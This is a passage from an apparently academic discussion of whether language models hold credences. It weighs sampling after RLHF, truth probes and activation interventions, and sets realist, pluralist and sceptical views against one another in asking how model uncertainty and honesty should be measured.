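Sampling has a different weakness, which is that its results depend on the user's settings. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, with no unlikely words excluded, may be a non-arbitrary choice because it preserves the distribution the model learned in training. That is reasonable for base models, but after RLHF no setting is neutral, because the weights already reflect the developer's choice of $\beta$, which affects how sharp the distribution is at a temperature of 1. In the two-option example, an answer with a 60% chance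 of being right gets a probability of 92% with $\beta = 0.1$, 80% with $\beta = 0.2$ and 65% with $\beta = 1$.

### Realism, pluralism and scepticism

A realist holds that the model has an underlying uncertainty, which the five readings measure with different errors. The best argument for this view is an inference to the best explanation, on which we should accept that credences exist if they explain models' behavior better than the alternatives do. Probes can predict whether statements are true, and Kumaran and colleagues could change Gemma 3's stated confidence by swapping activations between questions. A stored assessment of the answer would explain both results well.

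Keeling and Street point out that a probe's success has other possible explanations. A probe could also use something like desires about propositions, if the model had them and they happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might represent propositions only as true or false, without degrees. Realism also requires that one state, or a few closely related ones, underlie the various readings. Miao and Ungar, however, found nearly orthogonal directions for accuracy and stated confidence.

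That separation favours the view that no reading is privileged. Keeling and Street describe a behaviourist tradition in economics that treats credences as formal constructs derived from an agent's choices, which needn't correspond to anything in the agent's mind. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences are consistent enough acts as if it had exactly one set of credences. Language models often fail this condition. When Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified features for doubt in Qwen3 4B, the model declined to give many of its wrong answers but almost never lowered a top confidence rating. If one number fits the model's refusals and another fits its ratings, the best policy may be to choose a reading for each purpose and check that it works. For example, a developer who wants to filter out errors needs a number that separates right answers from wrong ones, whether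 or not that number is the model's belief.

Pluralism makes it harder to judge whether a model is honest. If a model's stated confidence is 95% and its probe confidence is 60%, a pluralist can't say that the model misreported its belief, because on this view neither number is a better measure of the belief. The pluralist can still say that the stated confidence doesn't reflect information that affects the model's other behaviour, which is a fault developers can measure and try to correct.

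Sceptics doubt that models have any beliefs to misreport. Their best argument is that training on human text would lead a model to write "I'm 80% sure" whether or not it had a credence of 80%, so the sentence is poor evidence of one. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further, arguing that words have literal meaning only with certain intentions behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these. On their view, a model that writes "80%" hasn't stated a probability. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) critically assess such attempts to debunk the idea that models have mental lives.

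The sceptical argument is strongest against stated confidence and weaker against evidence from activations, which doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. Calibration is still useful even if the argument is right, because a number can be a reliable guide without meaning anything to the system that produces it, as with the reading on a fuel gauge.

Someone who doubts that models have beliefs can still accept the question of whether tuning damages a model's uncertainty, if it means whether any signal in the tuned model separates its right answers from its wrong ones as well as before. Calling that signal the model's own uncertainty requires more evidence. Strengthening the signal should raise the model's stated confidence and P(True), make its sampled answers agree more often, and make it less likely to decline to answer, and these effects should persist when the question is reworded.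 The intervention studies tested some of these predictions on Gemma 4 and Qwen3, with mixed results.
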